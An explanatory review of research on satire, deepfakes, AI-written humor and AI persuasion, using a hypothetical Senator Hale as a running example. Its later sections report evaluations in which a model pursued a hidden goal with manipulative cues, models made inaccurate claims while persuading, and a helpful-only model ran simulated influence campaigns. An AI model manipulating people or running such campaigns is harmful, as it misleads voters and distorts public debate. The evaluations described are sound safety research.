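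A label also has to stay with the story when people copy it. *Culture & Society*, a page from the British fact-checking organization Full Fact, lists both a widely shared clip that The Onion first posted in 2008 and claims about Edward Snowden that came from a 2013 joke article. Anyone who saw these without the original source lacked the best clue that they were jokes.

Labeling some false stories can also make people trust the ones without labels. Quartz's *The risk of putting warning labels on election misinformation* describes research on this "implied truth" effect. The researchers warned that labels could increase false beliefs overall, but marking reliable sources as "verified" eliminated the effect in their study. If a platform labels The Onion but misses a smaller satirical site, readers might likewise infer from the missing label that the smaller site's stories are real.

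### Losing support over a video that viewers doubt

Most of the evidence that people can be influenced by something they don't believe comes from research on deepfakes, which are AI-generated or AI-altered videos that show people saying or doing things they never did. The videos in the following experiments were deceptive fakes rather than jokes, so the results apply to satire only by analogy.

In 2021, Michael Hameleers and three colleagues tested political deepfakes on more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. They published the results in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). Petrova (2026) describes the videos in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*. In the American video, Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathize with the rioters who broke into the US Capitol.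 In the Dutch one, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, seemed to give an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

Viewers found these videos far less believable than genuine ones, but their opinions of both politicians fell anyway. Opinions fell most among the politicians' own supporters, partly because people who already disliked them could not rate them much lower. Seeing the video twice made Americans think even worse of Pelosi without making the video any more believable. The videos damaged only the politicians themselves, and Americans who watched the Pelosi video did not become more supportive of the riot.

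Right after the video, some participants read a fact-check that refuted it point by point. They believed the video even less, but their opinion of the politician did not recover. Others read general advice on spotting false news before they watched, which made almost no difference. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week without either intervention.

In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) measured similar effects among 802 Austrians. Everyone saw a Facebook post with a video of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One group saw a genuine interview clip about the importance of Christianity in Europe. Another saw the same clip with a caption falsely claiming that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. A third saw a "cheapfake," in which the researchers used ordinary editing to add her words from other interviews. The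 last group saw a deepfake in which she seemed to say that Christian refugees were particularly welcome.

| Compared with the genuine clip (*d*) | Cheapfake | Deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the video | −0.31 | −0.63 |
| False belief that she favors Christian refugees | +0.44 | +0.30 |
| Opinion of her integrity | No significant difference | −0.30 |

The deepfake's effect on opinion would be about 7.5 points on Hale's 100-point scale. The false caption alone had no significant effect on belief or opinion.

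The result for belief is less secure because it comes from a single question about something close to what the videos showed. Participants' answers to three broader questions about the European Union did not differ significantly between groups. Cheapfake viewers also had some real evidence, since von der Leyen had said in another interview that Christian refugees were welcome.

Fact-checks may sometimes repair a reputation. Weikmann and colleagues cite another experiment in which journalistic fact-checks reduced the harm that fake videos did to a fictitious politician. Text-only fakes did not do substantial damage in that experiment. The same might be true of written jokes, but tests of fake scandals don't establish that.

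### Did the doubters themselves change their minds?

A video can have low average credibility and still do harm because a minority of viewers believe it. *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* reports a 2024 experiment in which 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands saw deepfakes of a prominent Democratic politician. The implausible deepfakes were less credible than a plausible one but did more damage to the politician.

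A fake video that fewer people believe could do more damage, even if nobody who saw through it changed their opinion. Suppose 40% of viewers believe a mildly embarrassing fake about Hale and lower their rating of him by 5 points, while 20% believe an outrageous one and lower their rating by 20 points. Hale's average rating falls by 2 points after the mild fake and by 4 after the outrageous one.

Two findings suggest that believing the content was real is not the whole explanation. Fact-checking reduced belief but did not win back support for Pelosi and Buma, although it should have won back some if only believers had turned against them. In the Austrian experiment, differences in how credible people found the videos did not explain the false belief about von der Leyen.

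Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, looked separately at people who said that a video was fake. In their first experiment, 75 Americans read a warning that they were about to see a deepfake, then watched a fictional official, John Carter, admit to taking a bribe. Another 100 people watched a version with slot machine noise covering the incriminating words. On a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 meant "impossible to say," the warned viewers rated Carter's guilt at 0.87 and the comparison group at −0.40.

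Of the 75 warned viewers, 52 agreed that the video was a deepfake, but 28 of those 52 still judged Carter guilty at least partly because of what he said in it. Results were similar in the later experiments, where 21 of 47 and 15 of 30 such viewers relied on a video they had called fake. The last experiment used a fictional vegan influencer who confessed to eating meat, so the effect wasn't limited to politics or serious crimes.

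The warnings still helped a good deal. In the second experiment, viewers of the deepfake rated Carter's guilt at 2.14 without a warning and 0.62 with a specific one. People who couldn't hear the confession rated it at −0.29, so the specific warning removed about 63% of the video's effect.

The remaining effect may have less worrying explanations. Clark and Lewandowsky counted people who answered "maybe" along with those who were sure the video was fake, and someone who is unsure has a reason to give the video some weight. Carter is also fictional, and participants knew almost nothing about him beyond the video. Filmgoers can call a character guilty while knowing the film is fiction, and some participants may have judged Carter the same way.

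Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, gave people more information to judge by. In their first experiment, 1,250 people in the UK read about a fictional hit-and-run accident, and most then watched an AI-generated witness blame a local politician. A warning that the video was probably fake and its content probably false reduced ratings of his guilt. But people who received the warning still thought him guiltier than did people who had only read about the accident. A lack of other information is therefore a less likely explanation for the video's influence on people who were warned, although the politician was still fictional.

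### From fake confessions to jokes

A deepfake confession looks like evidence, and a viewer who learns it is fake should stop treating it as evidence. The audiobook in the story about Hale was never evidence, and a reader who learns it is a joke may still assume that the satirist had something real in mind, such as a lobbyist who did write the bill. A satire label could therefore reduce the joke's influence less than a deepfake warning reduces the influence of a fake confession.

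Recognizing a message as a joke could also remove more of its influence, because people discount messages they see as jokes, whereas many deepfake viewers were probably trying to work out what had happened. The deepfake experiments can't show which effect is stronger, but they make it unsafe to assume that a message has no influence on people who recognize it as false.

### When the joke is a correction

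People can learn something true from satire even when they know it is satire. In *Fighting lies with facts or humor*, Boukes and Hameleers (2022) found that a satirical fact-check and a regular one reduced agreement with false claims about crime by similar amounts. Some of the 849 American participants read an article saying that crime was rising in the Miami area, when it was falling, and some versions also blamed undocumented Latino immigrants. The satirical fact-check carried The Onion's name, and a comparison group read an unrelated story about a hurricane.

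Compared with the hurricane story, the regular fact-check reduced agreement with the false claims by 0.78 points on a seven-point scale and the satirical one by 0.62, a difference that was not statistically significant. The regular fact-check changed the minds only of people who already leaned toward its view, while the satirical one seemed to work on everyone. This contrast was not statistically significant either, so it is weak evidence that humor persuades people despite their political loyalties.

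The satirical version added two funny quotations to the regular fact-check and kept its crime statistics and "pants on fire" rating. The experiment therefore shows that a correction can still work when it includes jokes, but it does not show that jokes could correct a false belief without the facts.

The satirical fact-check also had the unwanted effect of widening the gap between participants' feelings toward supporters of their own party and supporters of the other party. On a scale from −9 to 9, the gap was 0.92 points larger than among participants who read about the hurricane, a *d* of about 0.23. The regular fact-check had no significant effect on this gap on average, but the two fact-checks did not differ significantly from each other.

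### What a label can do

A reader learns less about whether a text is literal from an "AI-generated" label than from a "satire" label, because a language model can write a sincere report as easily as a mock one. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* describes an experiment in which such labels did not change the persuasiveness of policy messages, even though 92% of participants believed the label. Older people reacted more negatively to messages with an AI label. The messages were serious, so an audience might respond differently to a labeled joke if it thinks humor needs a human author.

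Vague labels can also do harm. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, a general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered ratings of Carter's guilt from 2.18 to 1.49 among people who watched a real recording of the actor's confession. The reminder did not make them significantly more likely to think the video was fake. A notice that a news feed "may contain satire" might likewise make readers doubt genuine reports without helping them spot the jokes.

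A specific satire label on the story about Hale should stop some readers from believing the audiobook exists, if they see the label. But if Hale's own staff wrote the bill, readers would also need a correction about the lobbyist, because satire often includes real facts and the label does not identify which parts are invented. Joke B contains nothing that readers are likely to mistake for news, so labeling it would give them no new information about Hale.

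## Can AI systems write humor that persuades?

A language model can write a dozen jokes about Senator Hale in seconds, but good ratings for those jokes wouldn't show that they could sway voters. A tenant can laugh at Joke B and think no less of Hale. Researchers have tested how funny AI-written humor is far more often than they have tested whether it changes anyone's mind. The number of people who post or like AI-made jokes doesn't show whether the jokes persuade either, because a joke can spread widely among people who already agree with it.

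### Is the humor any good?

Language models learn to predict likely text, but a punchline has to be unexpected. Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025) point out this conflict in *Who's Laughing Now?*, their survey of research on computer-written humor. They found little work on anything beyond puns and concluded that the best models were still worse at humor than people.

Models have done better in experiments that asked ordinary people to rate jokes. In 2024, Gorenz and Schwarz had people rate jokes without knowing who wrote them. *A funny companion* (Rao, Wu and Cai, 2025) reports that the raters found jokes by ChatGPT 3.5 as funny as human-written ones, and sometimes funnier.

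*One Does Not Simply Meme Alone* (Wu, Weber and Müller, 2025) reports a similar comparison using memes, here meaning popular images with new captions. Some participants wrote captions about work, food or sports alone, others wrote them with help from the model GPT-4o, and GPT-4o also wrote captions by itself. Another 98 people then rated 150 memes from each source. On average, the raters found the AI-only memes funnier and more creative than the other two sets. They were also more willing to share the AI-only memes than the human-only ones. These differences came mainly from the memes about work.

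The model's memes scored higher on average, but people wrote most of the four funniest. For a campaign that wants one joke to spread, the best few memes matter more than the average. The human writers were also amateurs recruited online rather than comedians.

Kim and Chilton (2025), in *AI Humor Generation*, set a harder test by comparing AI captions with the five most upvoted Instagram comments on each of 20 images. In their system, a model first describes the image and thinks of situations that young adults would recognize, such as a group project gone wrong. The system then writes 30 captions, and another model picks the best five. Raters preferred these captions to ones that GPT-4o wrote from a prompt alone, but scored them 0.08 points lower than the top Instagram comments on a five-point scale (*p* = 0.053). This result suggests that any gap was small, probably no more than about 0.16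 points, but a *p*-value just above the usual 0.05 threshold doesn't prove that the two sets were equally funny.

Some newer tests use AI judges instead of people. For *HumorGen* (2026), 15 models wrote jokes about 50 headlines, and another model chose the funnier joke in each of 5,250 pairs. GPT-5 came first, winning 605 of its 699 comparisons. *HumorRank* (2026) ranks nine models in a similar way, and two AI judges put them in nearly the same order. These rankings compare models only with one another, so they can't show how GPT-5 compares with a professional comedian.

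Agreement between AI judges is also weaker evidence than it seems. In *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026), five models played nearly 5,000 rounds of the party game Cards Against Humanity, choosing the funniest of ten punchlines in each round.

| Who chose the card | How often the choices matched |
|---|---|
| A model and the human player | 13–18% |
| Two different models | 21–45% |
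| The same model, with the cards in a new order | 50–63% |
| A random guess and the human player | 10% |
| The most popular card and the human player | 19% |

The models agreed with one another more than with people, partly because they shared habits unrelated to the joke. For example, all five favored some positions in the list, and they chose jokes about the body more often than people did, though GPT-5.2 did so only slightly more. Two AI judges might therefore agree on a ranking that people would reject. In *HumorRank*'s check for this, agreement between people and AI judges tracked agreement among people.

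The low agreement with human players may also make the models look worse than they are. Each round records one person's choice, and two people might often disagree about the funniest card. Even a statistical model trained on players' past choices predicted only about 20% of choices.

The models tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in late 2025. Developers have since released stronger models, which may well write better jokes.

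### Does an AI byline spoil the joke?

Rao and colleagues tested whether people enjoy a joke less when they believe a machine wrote it. They showed 57 Mandarin speakers the same 90 puns. One group believed that the puns came from an AI chatbot, and the other believed that they came from a person. Both groups found the puns about equally funny, but each group had fewer than 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

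Rao and colleagues also recorded participants' brain activity. When participants thought an AI was telling the pun, their brains responded more weakly to the word that didn't fit and more strongly later, when they were presumably judging the joke. Rao and colleagues suggest that people expected little of the AI and then had to revise their opinion of it.

An earlier study by Bower and Steyvers, which Rao and colleagues summarize, helps explain why people say they dislike AI humor. When participants had to guess who wrote each joke, they tended to attribute the bad ones to AI. When the researchers labeled the jokes as human or AI, the same jokes got similar ratings under either label.

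Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Human, Funnier*, built an AI stand-up comedian that joked about being an AI, and an audience of 32 found it funnier than an ordinary GPT chatbot. Political satire may be harder for an AI. A comedian who rents her apartment can mock Hale's housing bill as someone it hurts, but a chatbot can't honestly do that. Rao and colleagues also left out aggressive and dark humor, so their result may not hold for harsh (Juvenalian) satire.

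### Does it change minds?

Few experiments have shown people AI-written humor and then measured their beliefs or attitudes. One of the closest is Chang, Cai and Zhao's *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* (2025). They had ChatGPT 3.5 write 500-word messages about five lesser-known effects of smoking, including blindness and hip fractures. Some messages were humorous and others "serious and somber." Each of 480 American smokers read one of these messages or an unrelated essay on how tobacco grows.

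Smokers who read about the health effects thought they were more likely to suffer them than smokers who read the essay did, but their intentions to quit were not significantly stronger. Chang, Cai and Zhao also told some readers that experts had written the message and others that AI had. Readers found the experts more credible, but this made no difference to their beliefs or intentions.

The result is encouraging for health campaigns, but we can learn little about jokes from it. It combines the humorous and somber messages, so we can't tell what the humor added. The humorous messages also stated the health effects openly, so a fact-checker could have checked each effect. In that respect they are like the satirical fact-check that corrected false claims about crime, and unlike Joke B.

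The humor may not have been very funny, either. Participants' average rating for feeling happy, cheerful or amused was 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 5. About two-fifths of them read a humorous message, and even if everyone else had answered 1, those readers would have averaged only about 2.9.

In *Can a Funny Chatbot Make a Difference?*, Sun, Teljeur and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of humor better. They wrote a plain chatbot script that encouraged physical activity, then made a humorous version with the same basic content and length, using ChatGPT to add jokes that responded to what users typed. For ten days, 66 people each used the humorous chatbot, the plain one or neither. The humorous style increased physical activity over time, apparently because people found it more engaging.

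The size of this effect is uncertain because each group had only about 22 people, though daily measurements made the experiment more sensitive than a single survey would have been. The humor was gentle and friendly, and the chatbot was helping people do something most of them probably approved of already. Joke B would have to turn a tenant against a senator she likes, and do so in one reading, without ten days of friendly conversation.

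Other research on AI-written humor measures something else:

- *CrowdCounter* (2024) includes humor as one type of counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge hateful posts. One model's attempt at humor told a user that "your lack of knowledge about immigration is showing," which is closer to a plain insult. The dataset helps researchers train models to write such replies, but only an experiment with readers could show whether the replies reduce prejudice.
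- *When a Story Feels Like Mine* (2026) concerns older adults' empathy toward health stories that a language model wrote, some of them humorous. A reader can feel for a character without changing her view of the subject.
- *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* (2026) comes closer to politics, but its audience consists of language models that predict what people would think. Adding memes to online discussions significantly shifted the predicted opinions on nuclear energy and universal basic income. Since models and people often disagree about which joke is funniest, such predictions can't stand in for an experiment with people.

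The missing experiment would present the same accusation against a politician as an AI-written joke, a human-written joke and a serious AI-written message, with an unrelated text as a control. Researchers have already used parts of this design. For example, *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) describes an experiment that compared three humorous versions of a film-recommending chatbot with a serious version and one with no assigned personality.

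Until someone runs it, the best guide is the research on human-made satire, which found small average effects that vary widely. Those findings should apply to AI-written humor to some extent, because a reader who doesn't know who wrote a joke can respond only to the words, so the same line about Hale would affect her equally whether a model or a comedian wrote it.

But many of the satire experiments used clips of professional comedians such as Jon Stewart, while the tests of AI humor mostly compared short written jokes with the work of amateurs. A model that writes captions as well as amateurs do may still fall well short of *The Daily Show*.

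### AI memes in the 2024 election

People used AI-made humor in politics before researchers knew how it affects attitudes. For *The Meme Is the Message*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 239,526 Instagram images related to the US presidential election, posted between April and August 2024. One mocked Joe Biden's age by putting his head on a cyborg, with a caption about him preparing for the debate. It was obviously not a photograph. Others, such as a poster of Donald Trump in the style of *Back to the Future*, praised a candidate.

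About 10% of the images were memes, and about 15% of the memes were AI-made, so AI-made memes were roughly 1.5% of all the images. Automated tools did most of the labeling and were 85–92% accurate in a hand-checked sample, but even a small error rate can noticeably change the estimate for a category this rare. Chang, Chen and colleagues also classified memes by format, so the count may include captioned pictures that aren't jokes.

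Memes got more likes and comments than other images from accounts with similar numbers of followers, while AI-made images got fewer. AI-made memes did better than those two results would predict. Chang, Chen and colleagues think this is because a person had to pick a picture and fit it to a format that others would recognize. They acknowledge that popular accounts may simply use AI more.

None of this shows that the memes changed anyone's opinion. Someone who liked the cyborg picture may already have thought Biden too old, and someone who commented may have been angry about the picture. Chang, Chen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which political memes had minimal effects on attitudes and caused some backlash among strong partisans.

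The cyborg picture also differs from deceptive content, such as the faked voice recordings that spread misinformation in Slovakia before the American election. The makers of a faked recording want people to think it is real. Some AI-made content falls between the two. During the 2024 campaign, people shared AI-made cat memes that referred to an unsubstantiated claim that immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets. A viewer could see that the pictures were invented and still come to believe the claim, just as a listener can dismiss Joke A's audiobook as a joke and still believe the lobbyist is real.

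### Whom will a model mock?

A model that jokes about some people more readily than others could also influence people without anyone intending it. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, tested models for this unevenness with 80 requests for jokes, such as a one-liner in which one kind of person mocks another's appearance. They swapped the joker and the target and compared how often each model refused.

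The models were much more willing to help a less privileged person mock a more privileged one than the reverse. The largest gap was for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused jokes by wealthy people about poor people 67.5 percentage points more often than jokes by poor people about wealthy people. Four of the five models refused an average of 71% of requests for an American's joke about a Chinese person and 41% of requests for the reverse. The fifth, Grok 4, treated most pairs nearly equally, but its refusal rates differed by 25 percentage points between jokes by white people about Black people and the reverse.

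Kim, Son and colleagues regard these gaps as unfair because the models judge a request by who is asking rather than by the joke's content. Others could defend the gaps because a rich person's joke about the poor does more harm than a poor person's joke about the rich. Comedians follow a similar rule when they avoid "punching down." The two sides disagree about whether fairness means treating identical requests the same way or accounting for differences in power.

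The requests concerned social groups, not politicians, so the results don't show whether models favor one party. A model that refuses only jokes about less powerful people might mock any senator, but a model that protects certain social groups might refuse jokes about senators who belong to them. Suppose people ask a model for 1,000 jokes about Hale and 1,000 about his opponent, and it refuses 20% of the requests about Hale and 50% of those about his opponent because the opponent belongs to a group it protects. People would then have 800 jokes about Hale to share and 500 about his opponent, even though nobody had decided to help the opponent.

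Models may also be less inclined than people to joke about politics. When Fettach and colleagues had models choose punchlines, 6–8% of the models' choices involved politics or society, compared with 14% of people's. If models have the same preferences when they write jokes, someone who asks for a joke without naming a subject will get a political one less often than they would from a person.

### Stereotypes as a shortcut to a laugh

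A user who asks for a funny joke may get a prejudiced one. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) gave six open models the first halves of 10,000 jokes from Reddit and had them write punchlines. In one example, a model ended a joke about an Irish person with a pun on "bar," relying on the stereotype that the Irish drink too much. Automated raters scored stereotypical or toxic jokes 10–21% funnier on average than other jokes.

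One automated classifier detected stereotypes in about 55% of the punchlines, and in 59% when the models imitated famous comedians. These rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use, because Dogra and colleagues chose harmless beginnings from jokes that had stereotypical endings. Telling two of the models not to be offensive reduced the stereotypes, but 44% of one model's jokes and 52% of the other's still contained them.

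The link between stereotypes and funniness is less certain, because one of the humor raters was trained on Reddit votes and its ratings may only reflect the taste of Reddit users. Dogra and colleagues therefore also used human ratings of AI-written satirical headlines. People found 39 of GPT-4's headlines funny, and 8 of those (20.5%) contained stereotypes, compared with 5 of the other 55 (9.1%). The sample is too small for this difference to be statistically significant. The toxicity results are even harder to interpret, because the AI rater classified about 82% of the original, serious headlines as toxic.

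The finding matters when developers use such raters to choose jokes, even if people don't share the raters' taste. A system that writes five punchlines and keeps the highest-scoring one will tend to pick stereotypes more often than a system that chooses at random. A campaign worker who asks the first system for a joke about Hale's housing policy could end up posting one about his ethnicity or his tenants' poverty.

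### What AI adds if its jokes are only average

A campaign could gain from AI even if each joke were no better than a volunteer's, most simply by producing more jokes. In the meme experiment by Wu and colleagues, people with AI help produced more ideas and said they put in less effort. GPT-4o alone could write 20 captions from one request.

AI systems could also help campaigns tailor jokes to an audience. Kim and Chilton's system draws on a list of experiences common among young adults, and one of its models was trained on humorous Instagram comments. A campaign could change the list for each audience, giving tenants a joke about Hale and rent and homeowners one about Hale and property taxes. The system's captions show that this approach can make jokes funnier to a particular audience, but Kim and Chilton didn't test whether it makes them more persuasive.

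Generating more jokes helps only if someone can pick out the good ones. Wu and colleagues found that people with AI help had more ideas to choose their favorites from, but raters liked their memes no better than those of people who worked alone. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), an entry in a joke-writing contest, focuses on modeling what an audience prefers.

A campaign can avoid this problem by posting many jokes and repeating those that get the most likes. How much this helps depends on whether the jokes people like are also the ones that persuade them. Suppose the average joke lowers Hale's rating by 2 points on a 100-point scale, and jokes differ in their effects with a standard deviation of 3 points. If likes and effects follow bell curves, the expected effect of the best-liked joke is

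2 + *r* × 3 × *e*,

where *r* is the correlation between likes and persuasive effect, and *e* is the number of standard deviations by which the best-liked joke typically exceeds the average in likes. For the best of 10 jokes, *e* is about 1.54, and for the best of 100 it is about 2.51.

| Correlation between likes and persuasion | One joke at random | Best-liked of 10 | Best-liked of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
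| 1 (likes measure persuasion perfectly) | 2.0 points | 6.6 points | 9.5 points |
| 0.2 | 2.0 points | 2.9 points | 3.5 points |
| 0 | 2.0 points | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| −0.2 | 2.0 points | 1.1 points | 0.5 points |

If a campaign could perfectly measure how much each joke damages Hale, it could get a serious attack from a mediocre joke writer by generating enough jokes and picking the best. Choosing from a hundred jokes is little better than choosing from ten when the measure is weak. Likes could even be negatively correlated with damage, because people may discount the funniest jokes as only jokes. Choosing by likes would then make the campaign's humor less damaging to Hale.

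Measuring persuasion directly would remove this uncertainty but cost much more. AI has made jokes almost free to write, but researchers still have to pay for the survey answers that would show which ones work. If the standard deviation of people's ratings is 25, a researcher needs about 1,100 people who saw a joke and 1,100 who didn't to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect. Testing 100 jokes this way would take more than 110,000 people, even with a single shared comparison group.

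## Do current tests of AI persuasion cover humor?

Researchers who study AI persuasion already recruit people on nearly the scale needed to test 100 jokes about Senator Hale. Three leading studies involved about 94,000 people in total, but the researchers never told a model to be funny.

These studies don't include humor, but their method would suit Joke B well, because researchers measure persuasion by asking people for their opinions and don't need a proposition to check.

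### The prompts that researchers tried

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, report three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, covering 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy stance on a 100-point scale, chatted with one of 19 language models for two to ten turns, and then rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. For each persuasive conversation, the researchers picked one of eight prompts at random:

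- *Information*: present lots of facts and evidence.
- *Storytelling*: share personal experiences and build a narrative.
- *Deep canvassing*: draw out the person's views before arguing.
- *Norms*: show that other people agree, especially similar people.
- *Moral reframing*: connect the stance to the person's own values.
- *Debate*: use rhetorical techniques from the UK Parliament.
- *Mega*: use any or none of the strategies above.
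- *Basic*: be as persuasive as you can.

The information prompt moved opinion by 10.60 points on average, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by only 1.37 points, and moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic one.

Models given the basic or mega prompt were free to joke, and some probably did. But Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims rather than jokes, so their results don't show whether joking helped. Counting the jokes afterward wouldn't show this either, because a model may joke more with people who are already changing their minds. To find out, researchers would have to assign humor at random, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with facts and stories.

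The choice of issues also left little room for ridicule. The researchers took many of their topics from the website of the polling company YouGov and had GPT-4o remove any that directly referred to individual people. Satire tends to work better against people than against issues. If a model made tenants despise Hale without changing their view of his housing bill, an experiment that measured only opinions of the bill would show no effect.

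### What happens to a conversation with no claims

The information prompt worked best, so Hackenburg and colleagues measured the claim density of each conversation. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from the models' messages, and a version with web search rated their accuracy. Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.38).

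Accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims rose. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, down from 78%.

By this measure, Joke A adds one serious claim and Joke B adds none, but Joke B could still persuade people. The figure of 0.30 describes differences between eight prompts, none of which asked for ridicule, so it is no basis for predicting how people react to an insult.

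The accuracy score also doesn't reflect jokes that make no claims. For each conversation, the researchers calculated the share of claims that were accurate, then averaged those shares for each model. They left out conversations with no claims because there was no share to calculate. Suppose a model has 100 conversations about Hale. In 60 it discusses his voting record and gets 90% of its claims right, and in the other 40 it only tells jokes like Joke B. Its accuracy score is 90%, regardless of how the jokes affected Hale's reputation.

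Leaving out those 40 conversations is reasonable, because they contain nothing to check. But the people who had them would still count toward the persuasion result, so a reader who saw a persuasive model with 90% accuracy might assume that accurate claims did all the persuading.

### Counting manipulative cues

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes propensity, which is how often a model uses a technique, from efficacy, which is how much its output changes people. A model that ridicules politicians in one reply out of a thousand has a low propensity for ridicule, but its jokes may still be effective.

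Researchers at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. About a third of the participants read cards with one-sided arguments about a policy, an investment or a health supplement. The rest discussed one of these subjects with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of pushing them toward one side. The researchers told the model to use manipulative cues in half of these conversations and not to deceive anyone in the other half.

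A judge model then looked for eight cues in the conversations about policy: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, "othering and maligning," doubt about one's surroundings, doubt about one's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. Humor is not among them. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the tested model's replies when it was told to use them and in 8.8% when it was not.

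More than tripling the number of cues made little difference to how many people the model persuaded. Among people who initially held the opposing view on the policy, about 49% switched sides after talking to the model told to use cues, compared with about 46% after talking to the model not told to use them. That difference was not statistically significant. About 31% switched after reading the cards. Counting a model's jokes would therefore be a poor substitute for measuring how they affect people's views.

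Ridicule might still count as "othering and maligning," a cue the appendix defines as creating an in-group and an out-group and attributing negative characteristics to the out-group. The cue includes scapegoating, or unfairly blaming a particular person or group for something bad. Joke B attributes a weakness to one man and doesn't blame him for any outcome, so on a strict reading it doesn't qualify. "Politicians have the courage of whoever spoke to them last" might qualify because it disparages a group, and so might a joke that blames Hale alone for the city's rents.

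The judge model might not apply the definition consistently to such cases. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it matched human raters' answers only 57% of the time on a set with many borderline ones. The raters are an imperfect standard, since experts agreed with the judge model more than with laypeople. But a joke about a politician seems likely to be borderline, and even if the judge flagged it, the researchers would count it together with serious accusations.

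This cue deserves attention anyway, because people were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations that contained it. Appeals to fear and guilt had the opposite association. These correlations are weak evidence that the cues affected beliefs, since the model may have maligned opponents more when a participant seemed receptive. Akbulut and colleagues also did not correct for the number of correlations they tested. If disparagement does persuade, researchers would still need to test whether making it funny makes it more persuasive.

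Akbulut and colleagues did not assess using a model to write material for influence campaigns. Their test therefore does not cover a campaign worker who asks a model for a hundred jokes about Hale and posts the best ones.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. In 18,978 conversations, 6,923 participants talked to an AI or a human persuader, or had a neutral chat. The AI systems beat the debaters by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, had been paid to research them and could win up to £1,000.

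The AI's replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers limited the AI to about the same length and speed as the debaters, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

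The researchers gave every AI system the information prompt in the three experiments on political attitudes. A fourth experiment, on donations to Save the Children, used a prompt about what each donation achieves. The results therefore show only how well AI persuades with information.

The human persuaders could use any style, and in 71% of their conversations they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or attentive listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, which is some evidence against the idea that people have a better method that AI hasn't tried. But the persuaders chose their own approach, and the comparison doesn't separate jokes from other styles.

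| Study | What the researchers varied | What they measured | How ridicule might show up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Model, training, prompt, personalization, and conversation or single message | Agreement with policy stances | Only if it changed views of a policy |
| Akbulut and colleagues (2026) | Cards or AI, instructions to manipulate, subject and country | Beliefs and actions such as signing petitions | As "othering and maligning," if it disparaged a group or unfairly assigned blame |
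| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Human or AI persuader, coaching, and the AI's length and speed | Agreement with policy stances, and donations | Only if a persuader happened to use it |

### What AI developers report

AI companies publish system cards, which describe the safety tests they ran on a model, and frameworks that set out which risks they track. An early version of OpenAI's framework listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks, along with cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and models acting autonomously. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas and no longer includes persuasion. OpenAI now handles persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reports that the company would monitor how people use its models after release.

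In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's explanation that persuasion doesn't meet its definition of severe harm. He finds this unconvincing, and argues that the need for a wider response from society doesn't excuse OpenAI from tracking the risk. He also quotes the old framework's highest threshold, which a model would reach if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. A joke that lowers Hale's rating by 5 points falls far below that threshold, so restoring the old category wouldn't necessarily lead OpenAI to test satire.

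The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers cyberattacks, attempts to bypass safeguards, alignment and monitoring, but mentions no persuasion test. Monitoring could catch a campaign that asks for jokes about Hale, since the request might break the rules whether or not the jokes persuade anyone, but it can't measure how persuasive the jokes are.

Anthropic tests whether its models can run influence campaigns on their own. According to the summary page *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a model gets tools for a simulated social media platform, where it must deal with moderators and opponents. One scenario is a campaign to discourage people from voting. The testers use a "helpful-only" model, which has had less training to refuse harmful requests, to measure what it can do.

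This test is closer than the chat experiments to how a campaign would use jokes, because the model must spread its material as well as write it. But Anthropic cautions in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the test appears saturated and uses simulated targets. The model's helpful-only version scored in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Simulated targets are a particular problem for humor because AI judges often disagree with people about which joke is funniest.

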